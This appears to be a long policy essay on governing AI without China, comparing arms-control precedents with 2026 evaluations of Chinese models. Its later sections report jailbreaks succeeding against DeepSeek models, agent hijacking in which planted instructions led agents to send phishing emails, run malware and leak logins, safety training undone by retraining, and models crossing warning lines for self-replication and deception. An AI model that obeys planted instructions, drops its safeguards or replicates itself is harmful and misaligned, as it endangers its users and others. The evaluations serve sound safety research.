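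The Soviet Union began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, hid much of the work, which eventually involved tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

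The convention still did some good by giving states that didn't want these weapons a common rule and making the Soviet programme a violation that Moscow had to hide. But the Soviet signature did very little to protect other countries, and it may have done harm by making them feel safer than they were.

The Biological Weapons Convention weakens the claim that states are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it from the start, while China eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite having had no part in writing it. A state's interests and its chances of being caught probably matter more than who drafted the text.

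The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying parallel to AI among these cases. Biological research has many peaceful uses, the same laboratory can do peaceful or weapons work, and outsiders can see very little of what happens inside. Diplomats spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose American companies' secrets without reliably catching violations. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their data centres.

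### Withholding the technology

Garfinkel and Heim's third claim, that outside constraints only delay China, has a precedent. Between 1954 and 1958, the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements with China. They eventually covered almost every step from finding uranium to building a weapon, and in October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

The Soviet Union never shared all its weapons technology with China. Its specialists could discuss only a 1951 bomb design, and the first missiles it supplied were a type its own army had retired. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, concluded that Moscow wanted to stay well ahead by letting China copy outdated equipment.

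Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened after China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, in 1958 without consulting its ally. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would hold back the bomb model because news of the transfer might wreck its test-ban talks with the West. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Shen and Xia found that only nine of the thirty promised industrial projects were complete that September, and nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

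China tested its bomb four years later, in October 1964. How much sooner it would have done so with Soviet help is uncertain, but the Soviet letter allows a rough upper limit. According to the letter, China needed at least two more years just to produce the material for a bomb, so a test could not have come before mid-1961. If that was right, the cut-off set the test back by a little over three years at most. The Soviets had a motive to exaggerate, since they were arguing that the delay would do no harm.

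Other evidence is mixed. According to Time's *Red China*, foreign minister Chen Yi conceded before the test that the Soviet withdrawal and China's economic troubles, which included a catastrophic famine, had seriously delayed the programme. He was therefore not attributing the delay to the withdrawal alone. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites research by Liu and Liu, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets pulled out, which would make the delay small.

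The cut-off also made Beijing more determined. In July 1959 Prime Minister Zhou Enlai passed on the leadership's decision to start from the beginning and build a bomb within eight years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that the nuclear ministry relied on China's own resources from the second half of that year. The project, code-named 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter, took a little over five years, and China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. An official at the Soviet embassy later called the cut-off a blunder, because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow without leverage.

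China already had Soviet training, designs and a partly built nuclear industry when Soviet help stopped, so its 1964 bomb test does not show that denial always fails. Chinese official histories give most of the credit to the country's "single-handed efforts". *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) re-examines that view, and Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid. An embargo that starts before the target has learned how to make the technology should buy more time.

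The longest embargo of the Cold War gives some support to that. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology to communist countries. American estimates in the 1980s commonly put Soviet computing and microelectronics several years behind the West's, and as much as a decade behind in some areas.

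It is unclear how much of the Soviet technology lag CoCom caused. Soviet planners gave factories little reason to innovate, and in the late 1960s they chose to copy IBM's computers, an approach that inherently kept them behind. Some companies also evaded the export controls. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet navy's suppliers machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers, and the allies found out years later.

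CoCom's members disagreed about China. From 1952 they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but in 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions because they were costing it business and China could get many of the goods through Moscow anyway. An embargo by several countries lasts only as long as each of them thinks it is worth the lost sales.

### How much these cases can prove

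The test ban shows that an agreement can succeed without a major power, and the biological convention shows that a signature is not enough. But a handful of cases can't show how often either happens, which one would need to know to say that governance without China "will likely fail". People also tend to remember treaties that went dramatically right or wrong, so any short list leaves out the many dull agreements that some large country ignored without much consequence.

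Whether each treaty or embargo succeeded also depends on what one thinks it was meant to do. The test ban reduced fallout but failed to isolate China. Similarly, someone who wants an AI agreement to prevent reckless training everywhere will judge it by a stricter standard than someone who wants fewer accidents.

Time is another difficulty. These regimes worked slowly:

| Event | Start | End | Years |
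|---|---|---|---|
| China stops testing in the atmosphere after the 1963 ban | 1963 | 1980 | 17 |
| China joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1992 | 24 |
| China joins the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1991 | 4 |
| Scientists report the new CFC-11 emissions | 2013 | 2018 | 5 |
| Moscow admits to the biological programme after the convention takes effect | 1975 | 1992 | 17 |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost falls a hundredfold in four years, which is how long China took to join the ozone treaty. Belfield expects AI institutions to take years or decades too, though he thinks governments can build them in small steps from what they already have.

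Delay in joining an agreement does more harm when the technology can be copied. A state that joined the nuclear regime late could still secure its plutonium, but if a Chinese company released a dangerous open-weight model before China signed an AI agreement, nobody could recover the copies.

Governments ran the nuclear and biological programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. This could help, since a company that wants foreign customers has more to lose from trade restrictions than a weapons ministry does. But a government may also make a promise in good faith without knowing what its companies are doing, as seems to have happened with CFC-11.

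Belfield argues that frontier training can be monitored because it is physically conspicuous. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can find a building that uses that much power more easily than they could find a Soviet anthrax laboratory. But satellite images can't show whether the building is being used to train a model or serve customers, or whether anyone has tested the model for safety. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records to establish that, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes adequate monitoring between rival major powers as "highly difficult".

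## How far Chinese models trail the frontier in tests

China joined earlier treaties years or decades late, but in most tests from 2026 its best AI models are only three to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap is larger on some tests and almost zero on others.

### Turning a score into months

The basic way to convert a new model's test score into a time lag is to look up when a leading model first scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes the lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the new model's release date and *T* is the date when a closed model first reached the same score. If a Chinese model comes out in June with a score that an American model reached in February, it is four months behind.

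One test can mislead, because a model may be unusually good at one kind of question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, therefore puts many tests on one scale. It borrows a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out from exam results both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

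1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures it has recorded. This lets it compare models from different years even though it has replaced some of the tests.

On the published scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so tripling them raises a 50% chance to 75% and a 10% chance to 25%.

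### DeepSeek V4 Pro and its predecessors

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields. Each field counted equally towards the total. The model's results appear below alongside those of two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
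|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: repairing faults in real programs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and research-level problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level multiple choice | 96% | 91% | 90% |
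| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2: unfamiliar puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025: competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024: competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025: competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. Among older American models, GPT-5 scored closest to DeepSeek V4, and OpenAI had released it about eight months before DeepSeek V4 came out.

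CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models. It concluded that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by about eight months, which describes a typical gap rather than a growing one.

DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but finished about 200 points below it overall. Most of the difference comes from the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The hacking puzzles are the most relevant to other countries' security, and DeepSeek V4 scored 32% on them, less than half of GPT-5.5's score and no better than that of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The 32% is less certain than the other figures because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest.

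DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag of about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores, so it can't have picked them because DeepSeek V4 did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a fault in CAISI's test set-up less likely.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but did not give its lag in months. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking challenges in a set called Cybench, against 47% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 74% for GPT-5. Opus 4 was already more than five months old, so Kimi trailed by more than five months on that test. On one of the mathematics competitions, Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5.

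The next leading Chinese model trailed the frontier by less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, it scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6.

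Two evaluations on two release days can't establish a trend, and part of the change from eight months to six may come from when CAISI took the measurements. A country's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new best model and then grows until the next one. If no other Chinese model had overtaken DeepSeek V4 by the day before GLM-5.2 came out, China's best model was by then about ten months behind on CAISI's scale.

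### Single cyber tasks and whole attacks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only cyber abilities. It put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

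The institute ran two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest were suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to an expert with over ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

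The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. To finish it, a model has to carry out 32 steps in order, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The Chinese models did worse on this test. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 therefore lagged by more than seven months, so the headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2's lag. Two newer American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from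 just four months ago*.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than single tasks. When a model stalls, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. But whole attacks are closer to what a criminal or a hostile state would want from a model, so the longer lag on the networks may be more relevant. Neither test had defenders trying to stop the attack.

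The Chinese models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, the costs were:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full run of a simulated network attack | $85 | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| One single task, compared with Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | – | $6.12 | – |
| One single task, compared with Opus 4.5 | – | $12.50 | – | $0.28 |

The single-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 71 with DeepSeek V4. The extra runs help if the model sometimes gets through, but not if it always stalls at the same step. The institute did not buy access directly from the Chinese developers, so actual costs may differ.

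### Epoch AI and the Stanford index

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, regardless of country. Its figures are a fair guide to China because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, but they leave out Chinese companies' closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its general index of capabilities. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly".

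Epoch AI's newer results on particular skills show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails the closed frontier by six to seven months. The finding uses an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how furniture fits together.

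A lag measured in months can stay the same while the gap in ability changes, because the frontier doesn't always move at the same speed. If American developers make twice as much progress per month as they used to, a steady four-month lag means the gap in ability has doubled.

By another measure, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It used Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, the same leaderboard of users' preferences that Abiri cited. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

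Stanford HAI expressed this lead of 39 points as 2.7%, but the percentage means little. Only differences between scores matter on this scale, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing how often users prefer each model. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but few of those users test the models on tasks like a 32-step attack on a company network.

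### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is the best model for comparing the methods, because several groups measured it within weeks of its release:

| Measure | Older model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb calculated it | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's single cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
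| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The shortest lag comes from an index built largely on well-known benchmarks. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on similar ones. DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 on three tests, two of which were not public. The third, the set of hacking puzzles, was public, so secrecy can't fully explain the gaps. All three tests are also hard enough to separate good models from very good ones, whereas several models score above 95% on the mathematics tests.

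Developers can also adapt to public leaderboards. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect practice on the platform. A model's standing also depends on the skill tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed its hacking ability well below the American frontier, though above GLM-5.2's.

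Commentators were similarly divided. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual belief that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months and thought that the model's benchmark results probably overstated its ability. The cyber tests deserve more weight than a ranking of website design when assessing the risks that Garfinkel and Heim had in mind.

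The government tests may make Chinese models look weaker than they are. Models perform best when testers tailor their instructions and tools. UK AISI did little of this for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. A serious attacker could spend weeks on such adjustments, and could also retrain an open-weight model for the attack.

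Token limits matter for a similar reason. CAISI allowed each model about a million tokens for a hacking puzzle, counting most of the text a model reads at a discount. A model that needs many tokens may run out before it finishes, even if each token is cheap. An equal limit is fair in one sense, but an attacker's budget is in dollars, and a dollar buys far more work from DeepSeek V4 than from Opus 4.6.

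The chart behind the eight-month figure, however, includes only models that the public could use. OpenAI must have had GPT-5 working before releasing it, so the lag is longer when measured from when that level of ability first existed than from GPT-5's release. It is hard to say how much longer, because Chinese companies also have unreleased models.

No single correction would reconcile all these numbers. For cyber abilities, the best current estimate is that Chinese models trail by roughly four to seven months, probably towards the upper end for complete attacks. The evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking is weaker. Epoch AI found that the general gap widened by a month, while UK AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed by two or three months, and one new release could reverse either change.

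### What a lag of months allows

These lags measure how old American models were when Chinese models matched them. The next gap may take more or less time to close, which matters because American cyber abilities jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI counted the jump among the largest it had seen and warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat it. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2.

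If the lag stays between four and eight months, Chinese models should reach the April level between August and December 2026. Export controls may lengthen the lag, and distillation may shorten it. By the end of October, Chinese models had some of these abilities. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It succeeded for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This does not prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, but a model can be dangerous without matching the leader.

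The second step of Garfinkel and Heim's argument, that China can or will be able to build high-risk models, therefore looks sound for cyberattacks. The tests described here provide much less evidence about biological weapons. The Chinese models came close to the American ones on the tests' science questions, but answering an exam question about biology is much easier than making a pathogen.

A lag this short also weakens the plan to govern AI without China and rely on a lead over its models. In the example with invented numbers, delaying the careless bloc by three years cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while delaying it by eight months cuts the risk by only about 1 point.

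Even so, UK AISI thinks the gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models useful time to prepare. When an American company finds that its new model can break into common software, it can restrict access to the model and let the software's makers use it to look for flaws first. That head start ends if a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable model. By then, a software maker that repairs its flaws within weeks would be reasonably safe, but a hospital that takes a year to install the repair would still be vulnerable.

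## How well Chinese models' safeguards hold in tests

GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into an attack, but this is dangerous to other countries only if the model will do it for criminals or unprompted. No developer's safeguards are perfect, so whether Chinese models are unsafe in this sense depends partly on how their safeguards compare with those of other models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could get past the protections of every system they had examined, although safeguards were improving and some companies' were much stronger than others'.

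### DeepSeek's models under attack

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

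CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or website that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

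NIST's announcement gives only the ratio for hijacking. The rates could be 60% and 5%, or a much less alarming 12% and 1%. Hijacking is also mainly a danger to the people who use DeepSeek's models, while a jailbreak endangers anyone the user wants to attack. The jailbreak result therefore matters more to Garfinkel and Heim's argument.

These figures warrant caution. The Trump administration had told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI systems, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* also reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so it didn't test any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service.

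A later test by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, did use DeepSeek's service. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4 Pro harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack on its safeguards succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every field. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and the model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

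One of the successful attacks was a jailbreak already published for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked on V4 Pro without any changes, so DeepSeek had either not checked for a publicly known weakness or not managed to fix it. Struppek and colleagues didn't test American models the same way, so their results can't show how much Chinese and American safeguards differed in 2026.

In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model did better than DeepSeek's had. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

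GLM-5.2 was much less strict when nobody stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack from a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although it answered fewer than the other Chinese models.

In these tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with the filters that protect their public versions, and the open-weight models with no added filters. The comparison is fair for a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone downloads and runs privately, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

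### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards would stop it.

The main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for milestones from crashing the program to running the attacker's code, which would let them take over the target. The two institutes also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

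| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's score here is slightly higher than the 21% CAISI reported earlier in July.

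Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the target.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. The testers had to switch off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those safeguards are on in the public versions, so a member of the public can't get the performance in the last column of the table without bypassing them. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much on ExploitBench, but an attacker could get that help without having to bypass any safeguards.

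Security teams build exploits to find out which flaws are serious, so a model that refused all such work would make defence harder. OpenAI and Anthropic instead make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Moonshot could check customers of its own service in the same way, but not people who run the published weights themselves.

The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The assessment also covers only cyber abilities, so it does not show whether the model's safeguards work better in biology.

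### What Chinese developers and institutes publish

Chinese organisations also test models for dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, compares models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, and found that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but some reasoning models had crossed a yellow line for self-replication or deception.

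An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered eight Chinese and five American models. In the hacking puzzles, the models quickly solved the easier problems but failed those that needed long plans, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. That result was outdated five months later, when Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack. Liu and colleagues also found that reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working.

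The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has also run safety tests since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the academy published a 58-page safety report and an evaluation of coding models in November 2025. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's tests for frontier risks.

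Developers publish much less about their own models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

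In calculating the 3.6% figure, SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result towards its smaller or later versions, so a company that tested its flagship and then released nine variants would score 10%. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also warned that unpublished testing may exist, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). DeepSeek, for instance, says it evaluates its models' safety and tests them with simulated attacks, but foreign governments can't rely on results they haven't seen.

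The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' safety practices across countries. Seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its reviewers were strict with everybody:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
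| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies ranked below the three American leaders, but Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Z.ai and Alibaba did fairly well on current harms, a category that covers privacy and ordinary safety benchmarks. Risk assessment, which covers whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check, is more relevant to other states' security, and all three Chinese companies failed it.

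The Chinese companies' low grades may partly reflect secrecy. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the survey, whereas Z.ai and the four highest-ranked American companies did. But the reviewers also found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, meaning a plan for identifying dangerous abilities and responding to them.

### Why the results are weak

Poor results could come from less safety work, from open release or from lower ability, since a weaker model may be worse at recognising a trick. These explanations call for different responses. A company can choose to do more safety work, but better refusals won't solve a problem that comes from publishing the weights.

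In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for a group of four American models. The American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and one of the four performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost. If the 8% is a simple average, none of the four can have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate, so open weights and lower ability can't explain most of the gap. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek did less safety work, or less effective work.

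GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both open-weight models of fairly similar ability, yet GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to public jailbreaks and V4 Pro wasn't. The comparison is rough because the tests weren't identical, but it suggests that a Chinese developer can make safeguards noticeably stronger and still release the model's weights.

A less capable model can do less harm when its safeguards fail. Kimi K3 agreed to help with all the exploit tasks but never managed to run its own code. The Decoder suggests that this weakness might come from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way on an Anthropic model. That model's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would contain little about hacking. This explanation is speculative, but weak safeguards will matter more as Chinese models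 improve, whatever the cause of Kimi K3's weakness.

### What open release changes

As UK AISI notes, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses its means of detecting and stopping misuse. DeepSeek could block a newly discovered jailbreak on its own service, but not in copies people have already downloaded.

People who have the weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a few harmful examples are enough to undo safety training, and that even harmless retraining can weaken it by accident. Z.ai co-wrote the paper with Concordia AI, an independent Chinese AI safety organisation. CAISI likewise treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

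Retraining the largest models takes expertise and a lot of compute, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But if even one such group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, less skilled people can download it.

American open-weight models have the same problem. The low compliance rate of gpt-oss in CAISI's test offers no protection once somebody retrains the model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try retraining attacks on their own models before release, and cite OpenAI researchers who retrained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to see how much danger the models added. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most harm someone could do with it, so it should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model would.

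Some researchers identify removing dangerous material from the training data as the best defence, since a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge about software as attackers.

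In August 2026 Z.ai showed how a developer might handle a risky open release. Its model card for *GLM-5.3* says the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, though Z.ai had also trained it specifically to find software flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions.

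Z.ai's two-week delay is evidence that Chinese developers don't ignore these risks. It gave security partners a chance to test the model and prepare, but two weeks is very little time for everyone else who uses vulnerable software. The delay also gave Z.ai no additional control over GLM-5.3 once the weights were out.

### Behaviour outside the developer's control

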